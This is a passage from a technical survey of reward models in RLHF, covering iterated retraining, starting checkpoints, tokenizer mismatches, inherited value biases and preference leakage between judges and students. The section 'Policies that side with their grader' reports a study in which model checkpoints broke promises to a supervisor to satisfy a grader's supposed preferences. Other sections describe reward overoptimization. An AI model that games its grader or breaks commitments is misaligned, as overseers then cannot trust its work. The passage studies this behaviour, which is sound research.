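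*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of RLHF with small models. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labeled responses to 1,000 instructions. In the first round, the gold model's score collapsed once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive even at high KL divergence, but some overoptimization remained, and most methods improved little after the third round.

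The best results came from training each reward model on all the labels collected so far and restarting the policy from the SFT model. Policies that continued from the previous round instead often failed to recover from earlier overoptimization, even with a newer reward model. Averaging the scores of all the reward models so far was no better than using the latest one, at least with the smaller reward models.

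Relabelling preserves most of the important separation between the policy and the reward model. The policy influences which responses the reward model learns from, but people still decide which ones are better, and the reward model stays frozen within each round. The main drawbacks are the need for more labels and the time it takes to collect them.

### Retraining without new human labels

Ackermann and colleagues reuse the original comparisons but give more weight to those that the current policy would be likely to produce. The weight for a comparison is

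$$\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)\,\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y_w\mid x)\,\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

where $\pi$ is the current policy. If the preferred response is now $e^3$ times likelier and the other is $e$ times less likely, the comparison counts $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as much as before. Since retraining after every policy update would cost too much, they do it in stages. Policies trained this way beat both PPO with a frozen reward model and DPO on summarization and chat. However, a few comparisons can dominate once the policy has moved far, and no weighting can add information about a kind of response that the original data lacks.

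*Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2024) describes two ways to retrain the reward model on new responses that nobody has labelled. In the better one, the trained policy writes ten responses to each instruction, and software groups those with the same meaning. If the largest group is big enough, its highest-scoring response becomes the preferred one, and a random response from another group becomes the rejected one. These pairs are added to the human comparisons, and the policy then trains again from the SFT model. Human judges preferred the new policy's responses to those of a reference model 57.4% of the time, compared with 55.1% for ordinary PPO.

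Treating the policy's most common answer as the preferred one gives up more than relabelling by people does, because if the policy makes the same mistake in eight responses out of ten, the reward model learns to reward that mistake. The other method avoids such labels and instead trains the reward model to represent different responses to the same instruction in similar ways. It reached 56.5%.

*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) describes DIAL, a method that keeps adapting the reward model to the policy's latest responses during PPO. Policies trained with DIAL improved faster in true reward than those trained with a fixed reward model.

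### Feeding the policy's hidden states into the scoring head

The R2M method, from *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, gives the reward model access to the policy's internal state. Each training step works as follows:

1. The policy writes a group of responses to each prompt, and the software saves its final-layer hidden states at every token.
2. The reward model reads each response as usual and produces its own hidden state $h$ at the last token.
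3. A small attention module uses $h$ to pick out relevant information from the policy's hidden states and combines it into a new vector, $\hat h$.
4. The scoring head computes the reward from a mixture of the two, $r = w\cdot[\omega h + (1-\omega)\hat h]$. The weight $\omega$ starts near 1 and falls during training.
5. After the policy update, the highest- and lowest-scoring responses in each group become a new preference pair. Training on these pairs updates only the attention module and the head, with an extra loss term that widens the gaps between scores.

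The two models still have separate weights, but the reward model's scores now depend on the policy's weights. Suppose $\omega$ is 0.5 and a summary's $h$ and $\hat h$ would score 0.9 and 0.7 on their own, so its reward is 0.8. If a policy update changes $\hat h$ so that it would score 1.1, the reward for the same text rises to 1.0.

In the experiments, the benefits outweighed this risk. The policies were trained with RLOO, which compares each response's reward with the average reward of the other responses in its group. With a Llama 3 8B policy, R2M raised the length-adjusted win rate on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2 from 28.4% to 34.5%. Replacing the policy's hidden states with random noise lowered the win rate to 25.4%, so the hidden states must have contained useful information.

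The labels are a weaker point, because the reward model learns from its own rankings and may reinforce its errors. On the summarization task, updating an ordinary head on such labels reduced the win rate from 75.3% to 66.9%, while R2M raised it to 81.6%. The paper also treats higher rewards and larger policy changes as good signs, but overoptimization would produce both. The win rates are better evidence because the reward model doesn't determine them.

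### Policies that side with their grader

Gao and colleagues assumed that their policies were too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately. More recent models sometimes reason explicitly about how a grader (any automated process that scores their output) will judge them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested whether a model's beliefs about the grader change what it does.

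Researchers took checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training, and fine-tuned two copies of each on invented documents. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other's implied the reverse. The researchers then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when its documents implied that the grader rewarded completion, and 9% when they implied that it rewarded honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. The model had therefore become much more sensitive to the grader's supposed preferences during reinforcement learning.

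Separate weights don't prevent this, because the policy needs only a belief about what the grader rewards. Fresh labels may not reveal it because, as Højmark and colleagues point out, a model that follows the grader behaves the same as one that follows its developers' intentions whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

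## Choosing the starting checkpoint: the policy's own lineage or another

Much of a reward model's ability comes from the checkpoint it starts from. For best-of-N sampling, the evidence favours starting from whichever checkpoint produces the most accurate reward model. For PPO, one experiment found that policies gained much less from reward models outside their own lineage, but tests on policies from several developers don't show the same pattern.

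### The case for the policy's own lineage

The reward model usually starts from the policy's own SFT model, as *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) confirms. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), for example, every policy and reward model began as the same fine-tuned Gemma 9B model. This is convenient because the developer already has the checkpoint, and the two models share a tokenizer and a chat template.

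Starting the reward model from the policy's own lineage may also produce a better scorer. Cobbe and colleagues started their maths verifier from both the generator and the pretrained GPT-3 model that the generator was fine-tuned from. The verifier that started from the generator did slightly better. They suspect this was because it was already better fitted to the kind of text the generator produces. The two starting points differed only by two passes of fine-tuning over about 7,500 problems, so the comparison is weak evidence about unrelated models.

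Meta started Llama 2-Chat's reward models from chat checkpoints so that they would have the same knowledge as the chat model. A mismatch could lead the reward models to favour hallucinations, which are false statements presented as fact.

A mismatch between the facts stored in the policy and in the reward model could encourage the policy to make up answers in two ways. Suppose a user asks when a treaty was signed, and the policy can produce the correct date but the reward model can't recognize it. The score then depends on signs such as confidence and detail, and an invented date can score as well as the real one. Now suppose that only the reward model can identify the correct date. If it scores that date far above an admission of ignorance, the policy may learn to guess, because a lucky guess earns a high reward.

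Meta offered this as a reason for its design, not as an experimental result. Matching the two models' knowledge also has a drawback, because a reward model with the same factual errors as the policy will tend to reward outputs that contain them.

### Seventeen reward models and one policy

Malik and colleagues ran the most direct test of the starting checkpoint's effect on PPO. They trained the same policy, the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B, with each of 17 reward models, using prompts from Tülu 3's preference data and a KL penalty weight of 0.05. For each reward model, they tried several settings and reported the average score of the policy's best intermediate checkpoint on nine tasks from Tülu 3's evaluation suite.

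The policy averaged 54.1 before PPO. The version of Tülu 3 8B trained with DPO on the same preference data averaged 60.3, which is a rough reference for a good result.

| Reward models | Number | Score on reward model benchmark | Best-of-16 average | Average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu start, training prompts like those in PPO | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tülu start, other training prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
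| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct start | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Tülu start, preferences deliberately reversed | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

The best-of-16 and PPO averages cover different sets of tasks, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

All nine reward models in the top row improved the policy by five to seven points, even though their benchmark scores differed by nearly 19 points. The three reward models that started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest benchmark scores but improved the policy by only 0.4 to 2.3 points. The best of those three did no better in PPO than a reward model trained on reversed preferences, which scored 42.0 on the benchmark.

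Some of the reward models differed only in their starting checkpoint. Among those trained for one pass over the Tülu data at the same learning rate, two that started from Tülu's SFT model produced policies averaging 59.5 and 60.3, while one that started from Llama Instruct produced a policy averaging 56.4. When the training data also included the Skywork collection, about 80,000 comparisons selected from public datasets, the policy average was 60.4 with a reward model started from Tülu, and 54.5 and 55.8 with two started from Llama Instruct. Starting from Tülu therefore raised the average by roughly three to six points. The gap remained when Malik and colleagues lowered the weight of the KL penalty to 0.0325.

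The training prompts also mattered, but less. The two reward models in the second row started from the policy's own checkpoint but were trained only on the Skywork collection, whose prompts differ from those used in PPO. This mismatch did some harm, but adding the Skywork data to the Tülu data did not cause the same harm.

### What "lineage" means in this experiment

Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model for RLHF should come from the same lineage as the policy. Their experiment used Tülu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which both descend from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B base model and have the same architecture, size, pretraining and tokenizer. The Allen Institute for AI fine-tuned the base model to make Tülu, and Meta fine-tuned it to make Llama Instruct. The experiment therefore tested the effect of different later training and did not include a reward model with an unrelated base,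 such as Qwen or Gemma.

The reward model doesn't need to start from exactly the same checkpoint as the policy. Two of the nine successful reward models started from the Tülu model that had been through DPO and reinforcement learning after SFT. Policies trained with these two averaged 59.8 and 59.9, about as good as those trained with the other seven.

The experiment had only one policy, and its three reward models with a mismatched start all came from the same checkpoint, Llama Instruct. Something particular to that checkpoint could have caused the drop of several points, so the result doesn't show that an unrelated model would cause a larger drop than this close relative did.

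### Why best-of-N gave the opposite ranking

The reward models that started from Llama Instruct were the best of the 17 at choosing among the Tülu policy's responses. Malik and colleagues also ran this test with 113 reward models. Tülu's SFT model wrote 16 responses to each prompt from seven evaluations, covering maths, coding, instruction following, general reasoning, factual questions and chat. The reward models' average results had a linear correlation of 0.87 with their scores on the benchmark.

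So the Llama-based reward models could judge the initial policy's responses well, and the problem in PPO involved something that best-of-N doesn't depend on. One difference is that PPO changes the policy, and the reward model may be worse at judging the new responses. Another is that PPO depends on the size of the differences between scores, while best-of-N uses only their order.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, analysed those differences. They define the reward variance for a prompt $x$ as

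$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\right]$$

where $y$ and $y'$ are two independent responses from the policy $\pi$. The variance is low when the reward model gives similar scores to most of the responses the policy is likely to write. They proved that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

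$$\left(\text{average reward variance at the start}\right)^{-1/3}$$

For example, suppose half of one policy's summaries of the beach post score 0.9 and half score 0.1, which gives a variance of 0.16. Half of a second policy's summaries score 0.52 and half score 0.48, which gives a variance of 0.0004. The second variance is 400 times smaller, so the minimum training time is about 7.4 times longer, all else being equal. The reward model could still rank every pair of summaries correctly for both policies.

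Accuracy is therefore not enough to make a reward model useful for reinforcement learning. Razin and colleagues also proved that the best reward model can depend on the initial policy, because the same reward model may give widely different scores to one policy's responses and nearly equal scores to another's. Some of their proofs assume a simplified policy with an independent parameter for each response, and all assume exact gradients. Their experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters supported the theory.

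Low variance in the reward scores could explain Malik and colleagues' results. If the Llama-based reward models ranked Tülu's responses correctly but gave them similar scores, they would do well in best-of-N and poorly in PPO. A weaker KL penalty should then have helped, because small score differences would have had more influence on training. The gap remained, which is some evidence against this explanation, though the penalty was only modestly reduced. A direct test would measure the variance of each reward model's scores over the Tülu policy's responses.

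### The case for a stronger base

The policy's own lineage may not include a checkpoint that makes a good reward model for the task. The table below shows some of Malik and colleagues' best results for each starting checkpoint, using reward models trained on the Tülu and Skywork data together.

| Starting checkpoint | Overall | Maths | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B base | 64.9 | 61.2 | 82.7 |
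| Tülu 3 8B, SFT only | 68.2 | 57.9 | 89.8 |
| Tülu 3 8B, after DPO | 68.7 | 62.8 | 86.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.8 | 61.7 | 89.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B base | 68.2 | 68.3 | 83.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 73.3 | 71.6 | 79.8 |

The reward model that started from Qwen Instruct scored highest on maths, narrowly beating even a reward model ten times larger that started from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct and scored 69.9. This fits with the Qwen models' own strength in maths. But the Qwen-based reward model scored ten points lower on safety than the one that started from Tülu's SFT model, so a developer who chooses a base for its mathematical ability could end up with a reward model that is worse at judging harmful requests.

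Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues compared many more bases in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025). They trained reward models from 40 chat models with 0.5 to 10 billion parameters, all on the same small preference dataset, and tuned the learning rate for each. About half of the top 30 RewardBench entries at the end of 2024 had a Llama 3 base, but within each of three size groups, replacing the Llama 3 model with the best alternative raised the RewardBench score by 3% to 14% in relative terms. Models from the Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families consistently beat their Llama counterparts.

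Their search took about 4,500 GPU-hours, so they also looked for a way to predict which base models would do well. Many standard benchmarks correlated strongly with the final results, but none reliably identified the best few models. A formula based on the number of parameters and four benchmarks (two for coding, one for safety and one for instruction following) did better.

The starting checkpoint's stage of training matters as well as its model family. In Ahrabian and colleagues' experiments, a reward model that started from the Llama 3.1 8B base model scored 72.9, while one that started from Tülu's SFT checkpoint scored 84.2. Starting from later Tülu checkpoints gave lower scores, 81.6 from the DPO checkpoint and 80.2 from the reinforcement learning checkpoint. Malik and colleagues found no such decline on their own benchmark, perhaps because they trained on far more comparisons, which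 made the starting checkpoint matter less. In both studies, every chat model tested was a better starting point than its base model.

Ahrabian and colleagues measured only accuracy on RewardBench and trained no policies. Their gains should carry over to best-of-N if Malik and colleagues' correlation holds for other policies. They may not carry over to PPO, where the three most accurate of Malik and colleagues' 17 reward models were among the least useful.

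*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) similarly reports that reward models with higher RewardBench scores did not always lead to better results on the chat benchmark Arena-Hard. The experiments trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with reward models of different sizes, up to 72 billion parameters. The 7-billion-parameter reward model raised the policy's score largely by making its responses longer, while response lengths stayed much more stable with the largest one. The largest also led to about 3% higher accuracy on the AIME 2025 maths competition, although results on code differed by less than 1%. A reward model this much larger than the policy can't start from the policy's own checkpoint, but it may still come from the same model family.

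### Using a published reward model or its training data

The simplest reason to use another lineage is that a good reward model already exists. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scored 84.1 on Malik and colleagues' benchmark, while the best reward model they trained from any Tülu 8B checkpoint scored 68.7. Using a published model also avoids the need to collect comparisons.

For PPO, Malik and colleagues recommend copying the training recipe of a successful reward model instead of using the model itself. A developer with a Tülu policy would use the published comparisons and settings to train a new reward model from a Tülu checkpoint. This is possible only if the original developer released the data, and the new reward model may be less accurate than the original.

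*PoEM* (2026) suggests that a training recipe can reproduce much of a reward model's behaviour from a different starting checkpoint. The study compared Skywork's 8B Llama model with five smaller Skywork models, which were trained on the same preference data but started from Qwen3 and Llama 3.2. For responses to the same prompt, a weighted combination of the five explained 87% of the variation in the larger model's scores. A combination of nine reward models from other groups explained 55%. The best single Skywork model explained 84%, and the best single model from the other groups explained 43%.

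Shared training data therefore seems to make reward models agree even when their base models come from different developers. But four of those nine have benchmark scores, and those four were also less accurate than the Skywork models, which may explain part of the difference.

Some researchers choose different model families so that the models are less likely to share preferences. In the main experiment of *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026), the policy was a Qwen model, a Gemma model evaluated features of the policy's responses for the reward, and a Gemini model judged the results. The paper says this was meant to reduce self-preference and circularity, but notes that the judge can still have stylistic preferences.

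### Reward models on other developers' policies

If pairing a reward model with another developer's policy were as harmful as Malik and colleagues' result might suggest, reward models should do much better with policies from their own family. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) offers a rough check. Its PPO experiments trained four policies from three developers, using six reward models with different bases plus a smaller version of the paper's own reward model. The table lists the change in each policy's average over 20 benchmarks.

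| Reward model | Base | InternLM3 8B policy | Llama 3.1 8B policy | Qwen2.5 7B policy | Qwen2.5 32B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-Reward-7B | InternLM2 | +1.3 | +0.7 | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| InternLM2-Reward-20B | InternLM2 | +1.6 | +0.3 | +1.2 | +0.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-8B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | +1.4 | +1.9 | +2.1 | +1.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-27B | Gemma 2 27B | +1.9 | +2.1 | +2.9 | +2.2 |
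| WorldPM-72B | Qwen | +4.0 | +2.3 | +3.9 | +2.7 |
| POLAR-7B | InternLM2.5 | +6.7 | +9.0 | +6.0 | +6.0 |

The smaller Skywork model started from the same checkpoint as the Llama policy. It improved that policy by 1.9 points, about as much as it improved the two Qwen policies (2.1 and 1.6 points). The Gemma- and Qwen-based reward models improved the Llama policy slightly more, but they are also much larger. WorldPM, from Alibaba's Qwen group, improved the InternLM policy more than any other. Only InternLM2-Reward-7B shows a hint of a family advantage, since it slightly improved the newer InternLM policy but didn't improve the Qwen policies.

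Given these results, it is unlikely that using another developer's reward model always carries a large penalty. They do not rule out a smaller advantage for a shared lineage, because the reward models differ in size and training data as well as in base model. The smaller Skywork model may also have done worse because it was trained on Skywork's comparisons, while the PPO prompts came mostly from other public datasets. Malik and colleagues found that this kind of mismatch reduced the benefit of a matching starting checkpoint. A cleaner test would train reward models of equal size on the same comparisons, starting from several developers' models, and use each with several policies.

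POLAR-7B, Dou and colleagues' own reward model, did best on every policy and gave its largest improvement to the Llama policy, despite its InternLM base. It has a linear head, but it reads a reference response as well as the one it scores. In its own pretraining stage, it learned to recognize whether two responses came from the same model. Given two responses $a_1$ and $a_2$ from one model and a response $b$ from another, the loss is

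$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\left(r(x,a_1,a_2)-r(x,a_1,b)\right)$$

This is the Bradley-Terry loss with $a_1$ as the reference. Minimizing it raises the scores of responses that come from the same model as the reference. Dou and colleagues then fine-tuned POLAR on about 150,000 examples ranked by people, so that its scores would reflect quality.

POLAR's success does not show that lineage is irrelevant for an ordinary reward model. Its pretraining data contained responses from 184 models and checkpoints, including the Llama and Qwen policies in the table. Unlike an ordinary reward model, it also needed reference answers during PPO, which came from strong models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1.

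Dou and colleagues measured how much pretraining the reward model on many models' responses and giving it reference answers each contributed to the InternLM policy's results. The policy averaged 63.2 with both, 60.8 without the pretraining, and 59.7 with neither. The pretraining therefore seems to have helped more. Fine-tuning the policy directly on the same reference answers left its average almost unchanged, so the improvement did not come simply from imitating better models.

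### When the tokenizers differ

Malik and colleagues used only reward models that shared the policy's tokenizer, because PPO is complicated to implement with two different tokenizers. A tokenizer splits text into tokens and gives each one a number. Developers build their own tokenizers, so the number for "beach" in Llama's vocabulary may stand for something unrelated in Qwen's. If the software passes a Llama policy's token numbers directly to a Qwen-based reward model, the reward model receives scrambled text but may still return a normal-looking score.

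When each response gets a single score, the solution is to pass text between the models instead of token numbers:

1. The software converts the policy's tokens back into text.
2. It puts the prompt and response into the reward model's chat template and splits them with the reward model's tokenizer.
3. The reward model computes its score from the last token of this new sequence.
4. The software assigns that score to the last token of the policy's original sequence, where PPO expects it.

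The policy and the reward model can split the same text into token sequences of different lengths without causing a problem, because the reward model returns only one number. Best-of-N is simpler still, since it needs only the score and the text. The extra work is mostly in the training code, which has to handle two tokenizers, two templates and possibly two length limits.

Scores for parts of a response are harder to transfer. A reward model might score each sentence separately in a response that consists of "Bring water." and, on a new line, "Relax." The policy's tokenizer may combine the first full stop and the line break into one token. If the software tokenized each sentence separately, the first would end in a standalone full stop, which wouldn't match the policy's token at that point.

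*Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* (2025) solves this by tracking character positions. Counting from zero, the full stop is character 11. The policy's combined token covers characters 11 and 12, so the first sentence's reward goes to that token. The same method can work across two different tokenizers because both token sequences represent the same characters.

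If the reward model and policy use different tokenizers, it is also harder to start the value model as a copy of the reward model, because the value model's predictions must correspond to the policy's tokens. The developer can instead start the value model from one of the policy's checkpoints, or use GRPO, which doesn't need a value model.

Dou and colleagues' experiments show that PPO can work across model families with different tokenizers. Malik and colleagues restricted their pairings for practical reasons, but this left out the ones that would have tested whether lineage matters between models from different developers.

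### What best-of-N and PPO favour

For best-of-N, a developer should choose the reward model that is most accurate on the relevant kind of task, whatever its base model. A published model is often a good choice, but it is still worth testing on the policy's own responses, because the correlation of 0.87 came from a single, fairly weak policy. When Malik and colleagues tried stronger policies, more of the 16 responses were correct, so the choice of reward model made less difference.

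For PPO, a checkpoint from the policy's own lineage is the safer default, and the preference comparisons should include prompts like those in the reinforcement learning run. If that lineage is weak in an important area, another base may be worth trying, but a benchmark score isn't enough to choose between them. A short PPO run with each candidate gives much better evidence, provided the resulting policies are judged by something other than the reward model's own score.

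Before starting those runs, a developer could sample several responses to each of a few hundred prompts, score them with each candidate reward model and compare the reward variances. The scores need to be on a common scale before the comparison, because doubling every score quadruples the variance without making the reward model any better at distinguishing between responses.

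## What shared training data puts into both models

A reward model gets preferences as well as ability from its starting checkpoint, and training on comparisons does not fully replace those preferences. If the policy comes from similar pretraining, it may start with the same preferences, and the reward model can then strengthen a bias it should correct. The two models can also pick up the same bias later, when another model both writes the policy's training text and labels the reward model's comparisons. In some experiments, a trait has passed from one model to another that was trained on lists of numbers the first had generated.

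### Love, freedom and the base model

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) looked for inherited preferences in ten leading reward models, six built on Llama and four on Gemma. They wrote 54 versions of a question, half asking for the best thing in the world in one word and half for the worst. Each reward model scored the same list of words as answers. The words came from a dictionary that psychologists use to measure concern with agency, which covers individual goals (success, ability, freedom), and with communion, which covers relationships (love, family, friendship).

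When the question was about the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. When it was about the worst thing, the pattern reversed. This rules out the possibility that the models simply rank certain words higher whatever the question. The differences were medium-sized, about 0.4 standard deviations.

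The differences between the two families were also relative, since both put more communion words than agency words among their ten best answers. Across the tokens that both families share, the ten best answers of a Gemma-based model included five communion words on average and no agency words, while those of a Llama-based model included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

The ten published models differ in more than their base model. Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama-based ones has more than 8 billion. An earlier study by most of the same researchers scored every token in each model's vocabulary and included a more closely matched pair, two reward models that one developer had trained on the same comparisons. The highest-scoring answers were variants of "Love" with a Gemma base and "Freedom" with a Llama base.

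Christian and colleagues traced the difference back to the language models themselves. Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B showed the same pattern in the probabilities they gave to these words, both as chat models and as they came out of pretraining. To find the largest differences between two models, the researchers gave each token the score

$$s = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)(\log q - \log p)$$

where $p$ is its probability under Gemma and $q$ its probability under Llama. The first factor removes tokens that neither model would ever produce. A token with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.6 scores 0.63, while one with probabilities of one in a billion and one in a million scores almost nothing, despite a much larger ratio.

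Of 85,517 shared tokens, "Freedom" scored highest and "Love" second lowest, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" also outscored "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 chat models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters. The gap generally grew with model size, so using a larger base model probably won't remove it.

### How much the comparisons change

In a controlled experiment, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from the chat versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B. They trained both on the same comparisons with the same settings, using the Bradley-Terry loss and rank-32 LoRA adapters. After every 1,000 updates, they used each model to score the whole vocabulary.

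With Skywork's roughly 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the Llama and Gemma models was widest at the start, narrowed over the first four checkpoints, and then levelled off without closing. Samples of between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons from a second dataset gave similar results for similar amounts of data. More comparisons narrowed the gap, but it took about 100,000 to bring the two models close together.

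A Qwen2.5 3B model favoured communion even more than Gemma did. Its preference did not weaken during training on the Skywork data, and the model still differed from both other models after 106,000 comparisons.

Yang and colleagues' published reward models still showed a large gap between Llama and Gemma bases after training on more than 630,000 comparisons. They kept the original vocabulary layer in use during training, which made the reward models more accurate on unfamiliar text. Christian and colleagues suggest that this may also preserve the base model's biases, but nobody has yet compared the biases with and without this method.

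Nearly all of this evidence concerns one-word answers, which is its main limitation. The earlier study found similar patterns in answers of up to nine tokens, which is still far shorter than a normal response. The controlled runs used only small models with adapters, and training all the weights might have removed more of the bias. The experiments also did not train a policy with the reward models.

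### Biases that the comparisons add

The comparisons used to train a reward model can be a bigger source of bias than its base model. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) tested how reward models respond to prefixes that mention a race or gender. Each base model had its own consistent preferences before training, but the reward models built from them ended up with similar ones. They consistently favoured "black" over other racial prefixes and "woman" over other gender prefixes, which suggests that the bias came from the comparisons.

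Models also learn style preferences from comparisons. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models and judges preferred the more structured response 89.5% of the time and the more verbose one 60.1% of the time. Their preferences differed from people's on over half of the tests of vagueness and jargon. The study traced these biases to patterns in the data behind widely used reward models, and tried adding comparisons in which the vague or wordy response is labeled worse.

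Perhaps training overwrites a base model's preference when the comparisons contain a strong pattern of their own, and otherwise leaves it mostly intact. Few comparisons would bear on whether love is better than freedom, but nearly all involve responses that differ in length and structure.

Building the reward model from a different base model offers little protection against a bias in the comparisons used to train both models. If a developer trains a Qwen policy with DPO on a dataset that favours long answers, then selects among its responses with a Llama-based reward model trained on the same dataset, both the training and the selection favour long answers.

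### How a shared bias compounds

Under PPO's objective, the best policy multiplies each response's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. For two responses A and B, the rescaling cancels:

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} \times \exp\left(\frac{r_A - r_B}{\beta}\right)$$

Suppose that the policy can answer the question about the greatest thing with either "love" or "freedom", that people are evenly split between them, and that the policy starts by choosing "love" 60% of the time. Its odds are then 60:40, or 1.5. With $\beta = 0.5$, the result depends on the reward model as follows:

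| Reward model | Odds multiplied by | Final odds | "Love" after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores "love" 0.5 higher | 2.72 | 4.08 | 80% |
| Scores both equally | 1 | 1.5 | 60% |
| Scores "freedom" 0.5 higher | 0.37 | 0.55 | 36% |

A reward model that shares the policy's bias makes that bias much worse, while an unbiased one leaves it in place because the KL penalty keeps the policy near its starting point wherever the scores are equal. Christian and colleagues similarly argue that the KL penalty already carries the base model's biases into the final policy, and that an inherited bias in the reward model adds to them.

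The reward model with the opposite bias overshoots, leaving the policy 14 points from an even split, compared with 10 points for the unbiased one. To bring the policy to 50%, it would have to score "freedom" higher by $0.5\log 1.5$, or about 0.2, and there is no particular reason for a model from another lineage to be biased by that amount. A reward model chosen because it differs from the policy is therefore not necessarily accurate.

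The size of the bias matters only in relation to $\beta$. At InstructGPT's setting of 0.02, a score difference of 0.02 would raise "love" from 60% to 80%. The effect can also build up over repeated rounds. If the developer uses the 80% policy as the new reference model and trains again with the same reward model, "love" rises to 92%. These figures assume that training reaches the optimum, but a real run usually stops well short of it.

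### One model writes the text and a relative judges the result

The policy and its scorer can also pick up the same bias from a third model. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when a judge is related to the model that wrote the policy's training data. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, then fine-tuned "student" copies of Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B on each set of answers. The students started from pretrained checkpoints rather than chat models, to avoid traces of earlier training on other models' text.

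Each pair of students answered the questions in two chat benchmarks, and the models that had written their training data judged which did better. If $W_{ij}$ is student $i$'s win rate according to judge $j$, and $A_i$ is the average of the two judges' win rates for student $i$, the preference leakage score is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{ii}-A_i}{A_i}+\frac{W_{jj}-A_j}{A_j}\right)$$

For example, if two students are equally good on average, a score of 23.6% means that each judge gives its own student about 62% of the wins and the other judge gives that student about 38%. The scores, averaged over the two benchmarks, were:

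| Judges and data writers | Mistral 7B students | Qwen2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The effect was large in every pairing with Gemini and nearly absent in the pairings without it. Apart from ties, one student's win is the other's loss, so both halves of the formula depend on the same disagreement between the judges. We therefore can't tell from the score whether both judges are biased or only one.

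In a smaller test with human labels, Li and colleagues collected comparisons in which one response came from a model trained on GPT-4's outputs, such as Vicuna. As a judge, GPT-4 wrongly favoured that response 17.8 points more often than the other one. Adjusting its verdicts with a separate calibration set cut the difference to 7.3 points, while asking GPT-4 to reason step by step cut it only to 15.6.

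### How close the relation has to be

Using the Mistral students trained on GPT-4o and Gemini data, Li and colleagues varied the relation between the judge and the data writer.

| Relation of the judge to the data writer | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Data writer was itself trained on the judge's text | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family and series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
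| Same family, older series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |

Training on another model's text passed on nearly as much bias as using the same model, while having the same developer mattered far less. A lineage that lists only the checkpoints a model descends from would miss this training, the strongest indirect link between models.

The way the student learned also made a large difference. When the data writer only picked the better of two existing responses and the student trained on those choices with DPO, the score fell from 23.6% to 5.2%, so the student evidently picks up far more of the writer's habits from text than from labels. When the student only saw four examples in its prompt, the score was −2.7%.

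Style and format seem to account for much of the effect. When another model rewrote the responses to remove their distinctive style, the leakage score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing the formatting instead reduced it to 9.8%. The effect was weakest on questions with definite answers, such as maths problems. It increased steadily with the share of model-written text in the training data.

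### Later tests of leakage

*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) found no such effect in a system that coaches people on dental hygiene. The system's two student models, Qwen3 8B and Granite 4.1 8B, learned from data that Claude had generated, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol judged the results. If training on Claude's data makes a Claude judge more favourable, the gap between the two judges' scores should widen as the training set grows from 1,000 examples to its full size. No measure of quality showed the gap widening for both students. But 1,000 examples may already be enough to teach a student Claude's style, so that adding more makes little difference.

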